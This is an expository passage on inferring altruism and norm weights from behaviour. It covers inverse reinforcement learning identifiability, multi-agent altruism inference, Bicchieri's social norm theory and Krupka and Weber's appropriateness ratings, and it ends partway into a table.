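Observing the woman when she can help in secret would show whether she is the altruist or the reputation-seeker. Observing her in another office where everyone sees who helps would add nothing, and an office where others notice 95% of the time would add very little. The reputation-seeker would help there 71% of the time and the altruist 73%, so the researcher would need about two thousand choices to tell them apart. Cao and colleagues warn more generally that estimated probabilities always contain some error, and if the two environments are nearly alike, a small error in the probabilities can produce a large error in the inferred reward.

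According to Cao and colleagues' summary, Amin and Singh (2016) showed that a researcher who can choose the environments can recover the reward up to a constant and a scale factor, provided that the reward depends only on the state. The scale remains undetermined because Amin and Singh assume that people always take the best action, and doubling every reward doesn't change which action is best. The restriction to states is more serious for social preferences. If someone cares how a stranger became poor, a reward that depends only on the state can't capture this unless the description of the state includes that history.

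Rewards of this kind can carry over to new environments. Rawat and Rust describe how Fu and colleagues (2018) inferred rewards from the movements of a simulated four-legged ant and then disabled two of its legs. The ant learned to crawl when the inferred reward separated its goal from the workings of its original body, but failed completely under a method that did not separate them.

These results all assume that the researcher has the right model of how people choose. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, concluded that very mild errors in that model can lead to very large errors in the inferred reward. Mistakes about the environment can also mislead a researcher. Suppose the reputation-seeker correctly expects half of her secret help to become known. Helping in secret is then worth −1 + 1 = 0 to her, so she does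 it half the time. A researcher who believes nobody finds out will conclude that she values the colleague's gain at 1 and her own good standing at 1, although she places no value on the colleague's gain.

### Altruism in changing groups

The second environment can also be a different group of people, because what happens after someone acts depends on what the others do next. Villin and Dimitrakakis (2026), in *Inference of Altruism and Intrinsic Rewards in Multi-Agent Systems*, use this idea to separate how much an agent cares about others from what she wants for herself. Each agent in their model maximises

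own reward + w × (average of the other agents' own rewards).

An agent with a w of 0 is selfish, and one with a w of 1 values the others' average reward as much as her own. An agent with a w of −1 would give up a unit of her own reward to lower the others' average by one. The formula resembles Charness and Rabin's, but the inference is harder. Bruhin and colleagues knew how many points each option gave each student, whereas Villin and Dimitrakakis have to infer what each agent wants as well as how much she cares about the others.

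A cook who passes onions to her partner may like passing onions, or she may care about the partner, who can then make a soup. Suppose passing an onion is worth p to her in itself, the soup is worth g to the partner, and w is the weight she gives to the partner's gain, so her log odds of passing are p + w·g. If g is 2 and the log odds are 1, she might have p = 1 and w = 0, or p = 0 and w = 0.5. If her log odds fall to 0.6 with a second partner, to whom a soup is worth only 1, the only values that fit both cases are p = 0.2 and w = 0.4. In the full model, the researcher doesn't know g either and has to infer it from the partners' own behavior.

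Villin and Dimitrakakis assume that the agents are in a quantal response equilibrium, in which each agent follows the logit rule given how the others actually behave. They need one more agent than the game has players, and each agent must play in at least two groups. For a two-player game, three agents who form three pairs are enough. They prove that, under these conditions, the agents' behavior determines every w exactly, and every agent's own reward up to a constant, if and only if a rank condition holds for each agent.

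The rank condition is close to the one Cao and colleagues use. An agent's partners must behave so differently in her two groups that the same actions lead her to different futures. Formally, a matrix built from the transition probabilities in the two groups must have rank 2|S| − 1, where |S| is the number of states. This is the highest possible rank, because constant shifts always cancel. Villin and Dimitrakakis acknowledge that the condition is hard to check in practice.

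Villin and Dimitrakakis (2025) set out the proof in a preprint with the same title. They suppose that a researcher has the wrong w for one agent, and ask whether some other error could hide the mistake. An error in the value of future states could not, because the rank condition allows only constant shifts, while the effect of a wrong w varies from state to state. An error about what the agent wants could not hide it in both groups at once, because each group would need a different error. An error about what her partners want would conflict with the partners' own behavior in their two groups. The proof requires that the partners' rewards vary between states. If they did not, no amount of observation would show how much the agent cared about her partners.

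To test the idea, Villin and Dimitrakakis simulated random games with three players, 512 states and five actions. They drew each agent's w at random between −5 and 5. Four agents played in four different groups of three. Each inference method received 200 records of 1,000 steps, either all from one group or divided among the four groups. They scaled the squared error so that random guessing would score 1.

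They compared a direct method with a two-step method. The direct method calculates how likely the observed actions would be if the agents had certain rewards and were in equilibrium. The two-step method first estimates how the agents behave, then favors rewards under which that behavior is nearly optimal. They measured how close the behavior was to optimal either by how far the agents' choices are from logit responses to one another or by how much an agent could gain by changing her behavior.

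| Method | Error in w, four groups | Error in w, one group |
|---|---|---|
| Two-step, distance from logit responses | 0.024 | 0.352 |
| Two-step, possible gain from changing | 0.392 | 1.431 |
| Direct | 0.040 | 0.059 |

Observing several groups instead of one reduced the best method's error to about a fifteenth, but the direct method's only to two thirds. The direct method was already accurate with one group, for which the theorem gives no guarantee. It may have benefited from assuming that the agents were in equilibrium, which was true in the simulations. Both approaches also start from a prior, an assumption about how plausible each reward is before any data come in. In further simulations, Villin and Dimitrakakis made the prior on the agents' own rewards nearly uniform, and the estimates of these rewards became no better than guesses. The choices may have left much about the rewards undetermined,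 so that the estimates depended on the prior, or the algorithm that searches for plausible rewards may work badly without a strong prior.

Villin and Dimitrakakis also simulated a kitchen based on Overcooked, with three cooks who worked in pairs. One cook wanted to deliver soups, another to cook them, and the third to do both. All had a w between −0.25 and 0, so they were indifferent or slightly hostile to one another. The best method's error in w was 0.008 with data from all three pairs and 0.076 with data from only one pair.

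The researchers then replaced one cook with an AI agent that pursued the inferred rewards, and they set the agent's w themselves. With rewards inferred from all three pairs, a higher w made the agent more useful to its partner. With rewards from an existing method that observed a single pair, a higher w didn't help the partner and sometimes did harm, which can happen when an agent cares a lot about its partner but is wrong about what the partner wants.

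All of this evidence comes from simulated agents that satisfied the model's assumptions. The agents knew what the others wanted. Real people often have to guess, and a researcher may mistake a wrong guess for a lack of altruism. Each agent's own reward depended only on the state and her own action. All the agents followed their values equally closely, and the proof assumes that this shared precision is known.

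The most important assumption is that an agent has the same w in every group. Suppose the cook may care more about one partner than the other. The two equations become p + 2w₁ = 1 and p + w₂ = 0.6, which have three unknowns. She might get nothing from passing onions and have weights of 0.5 and 0.6, or value passing an onion at 0.4 and have weights of 0.3 and 0.2. Observing her with a third partner would add another equation, but also another unknown weight. Villin and Dimitrakakis describe the constant weight as a simplification and suggest letting altruism depend on the state and on what has happened before.

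### When the norm changes with the context

A similar problem arises if people care about norms and the norm differs between contexts. Suppose a person's utility is

U = V(payoffs) + γ·N(action, context).

Here V is the value she puts on the final payoffs, including any concern for other people's. N is how appropriate the action is in the context, and γ, the norm weight, is how much she cares about appropriateness. Cao and colleagues' remedy works because the second environment adds observations while the reward stays the same, but a new context may change N and therefore the reward.

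When C contexts offer the same K pairs of payoffs, choices in each context give K − 1 independent log odds. The differences in V add K − 1 unknowns, which are the same in every context, and the norm adds another K − 1 in each context. The researcher therefore has C(K − 1) equations and (C + 1)(K − 1) unknowns, even if she treats γ·N as a single quantity and already knows λ. Each new context adds as many unknowns as equations, so there are always K − 1 more unknowns than equations.

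An invented example shows the problem. In one version of a dictator game, a woman has $10 and a stranger has nothing, and she can keep everything or give the stranger $5. In another version, each of them has $5, and she can leave the money alone or take the stranger's $5. Either way, she chooses between $5 each and $10 for herself. Suppose that 60% of people choose the equal split in the first version and 70% in the second.

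The log odds of an equal split are ln(0.6/0.4) = 0.405 in the giving version and ln(0.7/0.3) = 0.847 in the taking version. A utility function that depends only on payoffs implies the same log odds in both, since V(5, 5) − V(10, 0) is the same. Such a function could still fit both versions if people followed their preferences about twice as closely in the taking version, but an economist would need a reason to assume this.

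With a norm in the utility function, both percentages are easy to explain. Write v for V(5, 5) − V(10, 0), and n for how much more appropriate it is to split the money than to end up with all of it. With λ = 1, the two equations are

v + γ·n(give) = 0.405

v + γ·n(take) = 0.847.

Subtracting the first from the second gives γ·[n(take) − n(give)] = 0.442. The choices determine this product but not its two factors. They also don't determine v, as the table shows.

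| Explanation | v | γ | n(give) | n(take) | Would split if no norm applied |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong concern for a mild norm | −0.037 | 0.884 | 0.5 | 1 | 49% |
| Weaker concern for a strict norm | −0.037 | 0.442 | 1 | 2 | 49% |
| No norm about giving, but one against taking | 0.405 | 0.442 | 0 | 1 | 60% |

Each row produces exactly 60% and 70%. How strongly people care about the norm matters to anyone who wants to change their behavior. A campaign might persuade people that keeping everything is less appropriate than they thought, raising n(give) by half a point. The share who give half would then rise from 60% to 70% if concern for the norm is strong, but only to 65% if it is weaker.

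Choices cannot separate these explanations, however many contexts a researcher observes. Multiplying γ by any positive number c and dividing N by c leaves the product γ·N the same for every action in every context, so every choice probability also stays the same. In contexts with the same payoffs, a researcher can also add a number to N for one of the options, the same in every context, and subtract γ times that number from V for that option without changing any choice probability. The first operation leads from the strong concern in the table to the weaker one, and the second leads from there to the explanation without a norm about giving.

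The researcher also cannot use the two percentages to predict the result of a third version of the game, for example one in which the woman has earned the $10. That version has its own n, and depending on its value, the share of equal splits could be anything between 0% and 100%. The researcher can therefore account for the result only after she has seen it.

### Restrictions on the norm

An economist who relies on choices can reasonably reply that the model need not let N vary without limit. Norms probably depend on a few features of a situation, which she can include in the model. Suppose she varies whether people give or take, whether they earned the money or received it by chance, and whether the total is $10 or $20, making eight versions of the game. If each feature shifts the log odds by a fixed amount, the model has only four unknowns: a starting value and three shifts. She can estimate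 them from four suitably chosen versions and test them on the other four.

Suppose the log odds of an equal split are 0.3 lower when people have earned the money and must give. Then they should also be 0.3 lower when people have earned it and would have to take, which implies that 63% will split equally. But if people object more strongly to taking money that a stranger has earned, this prediction will be too low. The experiment would reveal the mistake, and the economist could add an interaction between the two features. It would not reveal a similar mistake about a feature she has never varied, such as whether the stranger is a child.

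This restriction lets her predict behavior without separating γ from N, but the shift of 0.442 for taking is still a product of the two. She can set the scale of N, for instance by defining n(give) as 1, but then she can't tell whether people in one country care more about the norm than people in another or have a stricter norm. To get a scale that means the same in both countries, she needs data other than these choices, such as ratings of how appropriate each action is.

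Another restriction is to assume that no norm applies in some context, just as economists assume that doing nothing is worth 0. Choices in that context would fix v, and the value of γ·n in every other context would follow. Even in an anonymous laboratory experiment, though, people dividing money with a stranger may think there is a right way to do it.

A researcher can also look for something that changes how much people care about the norm without changing the norm itself. Suppose that an audience multiplies γ by a factor m, and that the share of equal splits rises from 60% to 70% in the giving version and from 70% to 85% in the taking version. The log odds in the two versions differ by 0.442 without an audience and by about 0.89 with one, so m is about 2. Doubling γ adds γ·n(give) to the log odds in the giving version, which rise from 0.405 to 0.847, so γ·n(give) is about 0.44 and v is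 about −0.04. This rules out the explanation without a norm about giving, because the share in the giving version would then have stayed at 60%. The choices still don't show whether people have a strong concern for a mild norm or a weaker concern for a strict one.

The calculation works only if an audience leaves V and N unchanged. V may change because people enjoy being praised whether or not they care about the norm, and N may change because they think someone who is being watched ought to give more. If N changes, there are only four percentages to determine five unknowns: v and a separate γ·n for each version with and without an audience. To defend the assumption, the researcher would need to know what people consider appropriate in each case, which cannot be inferred from their choices.

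## The case for asking people about norms

Researchers who need to know what people consider appropriate can ask them. Cristina Bicchieri thinks researchers should ask even when they know all the payoffs and options. In her theory, whether people want to share or cooperate depends on what they believe about others, so their choices show only what they want given those beliefs.

### What makes a rule a social norm

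Bicchieri (2005), in *A taste for fairness*, defines a social norm as a rule for a certain type of situation that enough members of a group know and prefer to follow on two conditions. They must expect enough others to follow it (an empirical expectation), and they must believe that enough others expect them to follow it (a normative expectation). Some people must also believe that others may punish them for breaking it.

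Bicchieri calls this a conditional preference. A norm exists when enough people have this preference, but they follow the norm only when they also hold the expectations the preference depends on. A norm can therefore exist while hardly anyone obeys it.

In *The Grammar of Society*, Bicchieri (2006) gives the example of a country where many people condemn bribery and the law forbids it, yet bribes are common. A researcher who knew that a woman there condemned bribery probably could not predict whether she would pay a bribe. Her disapproval is a personal normative belief, and she may still pay if she expects everyone else to.

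People can also behave alike for different reasons. Suppose everyone in a fishing village gives part of a large catch to the neighbors. They may do it from habit. It may be a custom, which in Bicchieri's later book *Norms in the Wild* (2017) means something people do because it meets their own needs, whatever others do. The villagers might, for example, need to get rid of fish that would otherwise rot. They may be following a social norm, or a descriptive norm, meaning that they want to do what others do. Or they may have a moral conviction that one should share, which doesn't depend on what anyone else does or thinks.

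| Why villagers share | They learn that most others have stopped | They learn that others no longer think one ought to share | They all get freezers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Habit | Keep sharing | Keep sharing | Keep sharing, at least at first |
| Custom | Keep sharing | Keep sharing | Stop |
| Descriptive norm | Stop | Keep sharing | Keep sharing while others do |
| Social norm | Stop | Stop | Keep sharing while the expectations last |
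| Moral conviction | Keep sharing | Keep sharing | Keep sharing |

Habit and moral conviction look almost the same in this table. A researcher could distinguish them by asking villagers whether people ought to share, or by making sharing less automatic, which should affect people who act from habit more.

### Givers who look alike

Conditional preferences make it harder to infer parameters from choices. Suppose that in each of two towns, 60 of 100 dictators give half of their $10, and everyone expects most others to do so. In the first town, all 60 would give half no matter what others did. In the second, 20 would give half regardless, and 40 do so only because they expect others to.

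An economist who fitted Fehr and Schmidt's model would conclude that 60% of people in each town have a β above 1/2. If everyone then learns that most dictators elsewhere keep the money, and comes to expect the same in their own town, 60 people still give in the first town but only 20 in the second. If the two kinds of giver respond to the price of giving in the same way, more dictator games under the old expectations would not have revealed this difference, even at new prices.

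### A utility function with a norm in it

Bicchieri's utility function for person i is

Uᵢ(s) = πᵢ(s) − kᵢ · max { πₘ(s₋ⱼ, Nⱼ(s₋ⱼ)) − πₘ(s), 0 }.

Here s describes what everyone does, and πᵢ(s) is player i's resulting payoff. Nⱼ(s₋ⱼ) is what the norm requires of player j, given what the others do. The difference in the braces is how much player m loses because j breaks the norm. The maximum is taken over every violator j and every other player m, so it is the largest loss that any player suffers from another player's violation. If nobody breaks the norm, it is 0.

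The number kᵢ is i's sensitivity to the norm, or her norm weight. Her utility falls by kᵢ for every dollar of that loss. Bicchieri lets kᵢ differ between norms, since someone may care a lot about equal sharing and much less about rewarding merit.

When two people divide money, the formula becomes much simpler:

U = own payoff − k·max(N − x, 0),

where x is what the recipient gets and N is what she should get according to the norm. Suppose they divide $10 and N is $5. A dictator who gives another dollar loses $1 and reduces the second term by k. She gives $5 if k is above 1 and nothing if it is below 1, which fits the clusters of gifts at nothing and at half.

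In the ultimatum game, a responder accepts an offer of x if x − k(5 − x) is positive, so she rejects any offer up to 5k/(1 + k). With k = 1, she rejects offers up to $2.50. A proposer with k = 0.5 who knows this offers slightly more than $2.50, although she would give nothing as a dictator. A proposer with k = 1.5 gives $5 in both games.

For gifts of up to half the money, Fehr and Schmidt's model makes the same predictions. The two utility functions are identical when N is half the money, the giver's k is 2β, and the responder's k is 2α. The standard games therefore cannot show whether a person dislikes inequality or dislikes breaking a rule of equal division.

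The models differ when the context changes. Falk, Fehr and Fischbacher ran an experiment that varied the proposer's alternative to an 8/2 division. Bicchieri reports that responders rejected 8/2 in 44.4% of cases when the alternative was an equal split, in 27% when it was 2/8, and in 9% when it was 10/0. She argues that responders' idea of the norm changed while their sensitivity to it stayed the same. With k = 1, a responder who thinks she should get $5 rejects $2. If she thinks she should get $3 from a proposer who could only choose between 8/2 and 10/0, she rejects only offers up to $1.50 and accepts the $2.

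Labels and entitlements may affect N in the same way. In an ultimatum game run by Hoffman and colleagues, proposers offered less when the instructions called them sellers or when they had won their role in a quiz, but responders did not reject more often. If responders had still thought they should get half, we would expect more rejections, so both sides seem to have revised their idea of a fair offer.

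But we cannot tell from the rejections alone that N changed. If a responder rejects offers up to $2 and accepts anything more, her k equals 2/(N − 2). She could have a k of 2/3 and think she should get $5, a k of 1 and think she should get $4, or a k of 2 and think she should get $3. A dictator who complies with the norm at least reveals N by the amount she gives, but one who keeps everything may have a low k or may think that no norm applies.

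The two expectations determine whether a norm applies, and so whether the formula's second term counts, but they do not appear in the formula. This makes the model very flexible, and Bicchieri herself warns that researchers can explain any data by adjusting a utility function afterwards.

An experiment by Dana, Weber and Kuang shows how much depends on N. Dictators could take $6 and leave the receiver $1, or take $5 and leave her $5, and 74% chose the equal split. In a second version, the receiver's two payoffs might be switched, so that taking $6 would leave her $5 and taking $5 would leave her $1. Dictators could find out privately at no cost, but 56% took the $6 without looking.

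In Fehr and Schmidt's model, people choose the equal split only if 5 > 6 − 5β, so their β must be above 0.2. Taking $6 without looking yields 6 − 3β on average, while looking and then choosing the kinder option yields 5.5 − 0.5β, so people who don't look must have a β below 0.2. Since 74% and 56% add to 130%, at least 30% of people would need a β both above and below 0.2. Bicchieri's model has the same problem if N stays at $5, because k would need to be above 0.25 in the first version and below it in the second.

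She concludes that N changed. In the first version, dictators could see that taking an extra dollar would make the receiver lose $4, and a norm of helping applied. In the second, they could avoid the norm by not finding out how their choice would affect the receiver. The receivers' answers give some evidence for this. In the first version, they all named the equal split as the most appropriate choice. In a related experiment with uncertainty, they all expected dictators to choose the option that was worst for the receiver. But the first question was about what is appropriate and the second was about what people do, so the answers don't show that either belief changed between the versions.

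Bicchieri's theory also makes a prediction that needs no adjustment afterwards. A receiver who doesn't know that a game is taking place cannot expect anything from the dictator, so the theory predicts that a large majority of dictators will take the $6, even when they know it leaves her only $1. A utility function defined on payoffs alone predicts that dictators will choose the same way whether or not the receiver knows about the game.

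### Asking in two steps

To use this theory without choosing N to fit the results, a researcher has to measure what people believe. *Experimental methods* (Charness, Dimant and colleagues, 2025) describes a two-step procedure that *Do the Right Thing* (Bicchieri and Xiao, 2009) introduced. In the first step, participants read about a dictator game and answer yes or no to whether the dictator should split the money approximately equally. These answers are their personal normative beliefs. The experimenter cannot check whether these answers are sincere, so she doesn't pay for them.

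In the second step, participants guess how many of the others said yes and earn money if they are right. These guesses measure normative expectations. To measure empirical expectations, the researcher separately asks what people do in the game and can again pay for accurate guesses, as Görges and Nosenzo note.

Suppose 70 out of 100 people say that dictators should share, but the 100 guess, on average, that only 40 said so. Comparing the two steps shows that they underestimate support for sharing, as the Saudi husbands underestimated support for women working.

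The answers can also show that a situation has no clear norm. Bicchieri asked 126 students at Carnegie Mellon University about a dictator game with $10. Of these students, 68% thought an equal split was fair, and 21% thought it fair to keep everything. But few expected an equal split, and 56% expected keeping everything to be the most common choice. When asked which divisions would be unfair or greedy, 56% said none would be. Bicchieri concluded that the dictator game has no obvious norm.

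She also asked the students which divisions they would reject as outsiders, if rejecting one left both players with nothing. Their beliefs about the most common division predicted whether they rejected any, but their beliefs about the fairest one did not. This suggests that people punish departures from what is usual more than departures from what they consider fair. But the students had no money at stake, and the survey shows only a correlation.

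A yes or no answer about one action reveals little about how people judge the alternatives. Bicchieri and Chavez (2010), in *Behaving as Expected*, therefore had participants judge three actions separately. Görges and Nosenzo point out that a group may condemn a norm violation severely or only mildly, which affects how much pressure people feel to comply. Other researchers use finer ratings of appropriateness and pay people for matching others' ratings.

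None of these questions measures k. Two people may expect others to share and believe that others think they should, yet only one may be willing to give up any money to comply. The questions also don't show whether a preference is conditional, because someone with a moral conviction may hold the same expectations as someone who follows a social norm.

### Do expectations cause giving?

Dictators who expect others to share may well give more often than dictators who don't. The expectation may cause the gift, but the choice may also shape the expectation, because a dictator who has decided to keep the money has a reason to believe that others would keep it too. In *Norm Manipulation, Norm Evasion*, Bicchieri and Chavez found a self-serving bias in people's beliefs about a fairness norm in a bargaining game. Görges and Nosenzo conclude that researchers must measure norms to show that norms affect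 behavior, but that measuring them is not enough. Something other than people's own choices must also change the norm.

Bicchieri and Xiao sent dictators messages about what others had done or approved of. *Do the Right Thing* reports that when the two kinds of expectation conflicted, dictators' expectations about what others would do predicted their own choices, and their expectations about what others approved of had no significant effect once the researchers controlled for expectations about behavior.

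This is good evidence that many givers are conditional, since a dictator who would give regardless has no reason to give less because others do. The result fits Bicchieri's definition of a social norm less neatly, because that definition requires both empirical and normative expectations. If a dictator hears that most people approve of sharing but few share, she lacks the empirical expectation and should keep the money. If she hears that most people share but few think one ought to, she lacks the normative expectation, and a social norm gives her no reason to share. If she shares anyway, she is following a descriptive norm. People who imitate others would therefore show an effect of empirical expectations alone.

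Messages also differ in how far people believe them. Suppose a message that most dictators keep the money reduces giving from 60% to 40%. Perhaps everyone believed it and a fifth of all dictators were conditional givers, or only half believed it and two fifths were. The researcher needs to elicit expectations after the message to tell which. If the share of dictators who expected most others to give fell from 80% to 40%, giving fell by half a percentage point for each percentage point drop in that share.

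That calculation assumes that the message changed only one expectation, but people who hear that others keep the money may also infer that others approve of keeping it. With two messages, a researcher can separate the effects. Suppose the message about behavior reduces the share with the empirical expectation by 40 points and the share with the normative one by 10, while the message about approval does the reverse. Giving falls by 22 points after the first message and by 13 after the second. If a and b are the effects of the two expectations, then

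40a + 10b = 22

10a + 40b = 13.

The solution is a = 0.5 and b = 0.2, so the empirical expectation matters two and a half times as much as the normative one. This assumes that the two effects add together. If people comply only when they hold both expectations, as Bicchieri's definition requires, the effect of one depends on whether they hold the other, and the researcher has to combine the messages to test for this.

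Even then, the researcher has measured how giving responds to expectations, not the norm weight k. If a dictator stops giving when she hears that others keep the money, her k was above 1 for the norm as she had understood it, but it could have been 1.1 or 5. To measure k, the researcher would have to make giving more expensive while keeping expectations the same.

### Norms that only one side can check

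In the ultimatum game, a researcher can also change what people expect by changing what the responder knows. In an experiment by Kagel and colleagues, which Bicchieri describes, players divided 100 chips that were worth three times as much to the proposer as to the responder, so dividing the money equally meant giving the responder 75 chips. When only proposers knew this, they offered 47% of the chips on average, and responders rejected 8% of offers. When both sides knew, responders rejected 52% of offers in the first three rounds, and by the tenth round proposers were offering about 64 chips. Many proposers apparently cared more about looking fair or avoiding rejection than about dividing the money equally.

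Bicchieri and Chavez used the same idea but also asked people what they considered fair. Proposers could choose an equal division, an unequal one, or a coin toss to decide between them, and the researchers varied what responders knew about these options. A coin toss gives both players a fair chance, so a responder may accept the smaller share if she knows a coin decided it. If she can't tell whether the proposer tossed a coin, the proposer can choose the unequal division and let her think it was bad luck.

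Both behavior and judgments of fairness changed with what responders knew, and proposers and responders largely agreed on which options were fair. *Fairness Norms and Theory of Mind in an Ultimatum Game* (Castelli, Massaro and colleagues, 2014) later used the design with children. According to that paper, the adults in the earlier study complied with the norm when they faced sanctions and disregarded it when nobody could detect a violation.

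In this design, people's answers show which offers they consider fair in each version, so the researcher has evidence about N that does not come from responders' rejections. The rejection rates in Falk and colleagues' experiment could not supply this evidence. With N known, the lowest offer a responder accepts determines her k. If her k is the same in every version, the theory has passed a real test, because N was not inferred from the rejections.

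Proposers' offers reveal less, because a proposer who behaves better when the responder can check may have a high k and be responding to what the responder now expects of her, or she may have a k of 0 and fear rejection. The researcher could distinguish these by repeating the game without the right to reject. Responders would still know what the proposer did but couldn't punish her, so a proposer who feared only rejection would keep as much as she could.

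The agreement between proposers and responders also makes the result harder to interpret. Bicchieri and Chavez attribute the changes in behavior to normative expectations. Capraro and Perc read the same experiment as evidence that responders follow personal norms, because responders tended to reject offers they themselves considered unfair. When people think an offer is unfair and believe others agree, either belief could explain why they reject it. To tell which one matters, an experimenter could find responders who consider an offer unfair and truthfully tell a random half of them that most other people consider it fair. If that half accepts the offer more often than the other half, normative expectations matter, provided the message hasn't also changed their own view of what is fair.

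## Estimating the weight people give to norms

A researcher who knows what people consider appropriate still has to find out how much money they would give up to comply. In the invented giving and taking games, 60% of people split the money equally when they had to give and 70% when the alternative was to take. Those choices determined only the product γ·[n(take) − n(give)] = 0.442, where γ is the norm weight and n is how much more appropriate it is in each game to split the money than to end up with all of it. If the researcher measures n separately, she can solve for γ.

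Krupka and Weber's *Identifying Social Norms Using Coordination Games* (2013) introduced a way to estimate the weight people give to norms. One group rates the actions in a game without playing it, and another group plays the game without seeing the ratings.

### Paying people to agree

Krupka and Weber recruited 199 raters at three American universities. Each rater read a description of a dictator game and judged every action the dictator could take as very socially inappropriate, somewhat inappropriate, somewhat appropriate or very appropriate. At the end of the session, the experimenter picked one situation and one action at random. Everyone whose rating of that action matched the most common rating in the room earned an extra $5 in Pittsburgh or $10 in Michigan.

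The payment gives raters a reason to report what they think others will answer, even if they disagree with it. They could all earn the money by ticking "very appropriate" every time, but they can't talk to each other, so they need an answer that stands out to everyone, which the economist Thomas Schelling called a focal point. Krupka and Weber reasoned that if people share a view of what is right, that view will be the focal point. They left out a neutral category because raters might have settled on it just for being in the middle.

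The four answers score −1, −1/3, 1/3 and 1, and the appropriateness rating of an action a, N(a), is its average score. In Bicchieri's formula, N is the amount of money a norm requires. Here each action has its own N, so an action can be slightly wrong or very wrong.

### Completing the example

Suppose raters put the gap between splitting the money and keeping it all at 1.2 points when people give and at 1.4 points when they take. Then

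γ = 0.442/(1.4 − 1.2) = 2.21.

In the giving game, v + 2.21 × 1.2 = 0.405, so the money term v is −2.25. Each point of appropriateness raises the log odds of an equal split by 2.21, and the $5 that a split costs lowers them by 2.25. The three earlier explanations of these choices fail because each implied that the gap at least doubles when people take.

Testing the model requires a third version of the game, because the model has two unknowns and almost any two percentages from these two versions would have produced a value for each. If raters put the gap in that version at 1.0, the log odds are −2.25 + 2.21 = −0.04, so the model predicts that about 49% of people will split the money. If 65% do, something in the model is wrong.

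The prediction assumes that people care equally about norms in all three versions and that the steps on the rating scale are equal. But the distance from "somewhat" to "very" may not equal the distance from "somewhat inappropriate" to "somewhat appropriate". If the gap of 1.4 should count as 1.6, γ falls to 1.11 and the prediction rises to 55%. Small errors matter too, because the calculation divides by a small difference. With a gap of 1.3 instead of 1.4, γ is 4.42 and the prediction is 38%.

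### Giving and taking for real money

Krupka and Weber's utility function is

u(a) = V(π(a)) + γN(a),

where π(a) is the dictator's own payoff from action a. Unlike in the earlier formula, V leaves out any concern for other people's payoffs, so a wish to help the recipient can affect choices only through N.

In their standard game, the dictator starts with $10 and the recipient with nothing, and the dictator can give any whole number of dollars. In their "bully" game, each starts with $5, and the dictator can give or take up to $5. Both games offer the same eleven divisions. The ratings for divisions that leave the dictator with at least half were as follows.

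| Dictator / recipient | Standard game | Bully game |
|---|---|---|
| $10 / $0 | −0.80 | −0.90 |
| $9 / $1 | −0.64 | −0.83 |
| $8 / $2 | −0.44 | −0.67 |
| $7 / $3 | −0.16 | −0.38 |
| $6 / $4 | 0.14 | −0.09 |
| $5 / $5 | 0.87 | 0.93 |

Krupka and Weber drew two predictions from these ratings. More dictators should split the money equally in the bully game, because every division that favors the dictator is rated lower there. Those who don't split equally should also be more likely to leave the recipient with nothing, because moving from $8/$2 to $10/$0 lowers the rating by only 0.23 in the bully game, compared with 0.36 in the standard game.

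To test the predictions, they asked students to stay behind after large lectures at Carnegie Mellon. Each dictator went into the hallway alone, divided the dollar bills between two envelopes and dropped the recipient's envelope into a box. The 52 dictators in the standard game gave $2.46 on average, while the 54 in the bully game left the recipient with an average of $3.11. Excluding the nine dictators who gave away more than half, 17% split the money equally in the standard game and 37% did in the bully game.

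The evidence for the second prediction is weaker. Among dictators who left the recipient with less than $5, 40% left nothing in the standard game and 52% did in the bully game. Krupka and Weber report that this difference is significant (p = 0.03) in a regression that controls for class size. In the raw counts, though, the difference is only about as large as its standard error.

They then estimated the weights with the logit choice rule, assuming that every dollar is worth the same amount, β, to the dictator. The estimates were β = 0.656 and γ = 1.858. Going from a very inappropriate action to a very appropriate one raises N by 2, so dictators were willing to give up 2γ/β, or about $5.66, to do the very appropriate thing instead.

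Putting these weights and the ratings back into the logit rule shows how well the model fits.

| Recipient gets | Standard, observed | Standard, model | Bully, observed | Bully, model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 31% | 23% | 30% | 24% |
| $1 to $4 | 46% | 48% | 28% | 40% |
| $5 | 15% | 19% | 33% | 27% |
| More than $5 | 8% | 10% | 9% | 10% |

The model correctly predicts the direction of the main changes but predicts less than half of the increase in equal splits. An experimenter would need about 500 dictators in each game to reliably detect an increase as small as the predicted one. That may be one reason why Capraro and colleagues list four experiments in which the taking version made no difference.

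Krupka and Weber's (2008) working paper of the same title reports an earlier stage of the study, with 115 raters and 37 dictators in the standard game. The ratings were similar: −0.86 for keeping everything and 0.90 for an equal split in the standard game, and −0.91 and 0.96 in the bully game. The difference in average gifts was smaller, $2.62 against $2.88, and only marginally significant. The counts for the bully game match those in the 2013 article, but the average does not. Krupka and Weber calculated how large γ must be for someone to prefer one action to another, but did not yet estimate β and γ.

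### What the estimate rests on

The invented example obtained γ by comparing two versions of a game. The same calculation with Krupka and Weber's data gives a very different answer from theirs. In the standard game, 8 dictators split equally and 16 kept everything, so the log odds of a split between these two options were −0.69. In the bully game the numbers were 18 and 16, and the log odds were 0.12. The gap in appropriateness was 1.67 in the first game and 1.83 in the second. Dividing the change in log odds by the change in the gap gives

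γ = 0.81/0.16 = 5.1,

almost three times the published estimate. With so few dictators, the 95% margin of error runs from about −2 to 12, so this does not contradict the published figure. But it shows how little the difference between the two games reveals about γ. The published estimate is more precise because it also uses comparisons between divisions within each game, such as how often dictators chose $8/$2 rather than $6/$4.

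Those comparisons are harder to interpret. Within each game, actions that leave the recipient with more money also have higher ratings, up to an equal split. A dictator who cares about the recipient, or who dislikes being ahead, would therefore choose much like one who follows the norm. The utility function has no term for the recipient's payoff, so the estimate of γ may partly reflect altruism. A researcher could add such a term, but would have to rely mainly on the small difference between the games to separate its effect from that of γ. Two contexts in which the same division has very different ratings would separate the effects better.

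### The same weights in other experiments

Krupka and Weber found such contexts in experiments that others had run. Lazear, Malmendier and Weber had let some dictators opt out of the game. A dictator who opted out received $10, and the recipient got nothing and never learned that there had been a game. Opting out gave the same payoffs as playing and keeping everything, but average giving fell by about half when this option was available.

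On average, raters gave −0.80 to keeping everything in the standard game and −0.07 to opting out. Krupka and Weber estimated β at 0.811 and γ at 2.304. With these weights, the odds of keeping everything rather than splitting equally are about 1.2 to 1 in the standard game, while the odds of opting out rather than splitting equally are about 6.6 to 1. This fits Bicchieri's view that recipients who know nothing about a game cannot expect anything from the dictator. However, raters disagreed about opting out more than about most other actions, so the average of −0.07 reflects a lack of consensus as much as a shared view that opting out is nearly neutral.

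Ratings also help explain why dictators in List's experiment gave less when they could take $1 from the recipient. Giving nothing had a rating of −0.75 when taking was impossible and −0.26 when it was possible, so a dictator who gave nothing looked better if she could have taken money.

| Experiment | β, per dollar | γ | 2γ/β | 2γ/β as a share of the money to divide |
|---|---|---|---|---|
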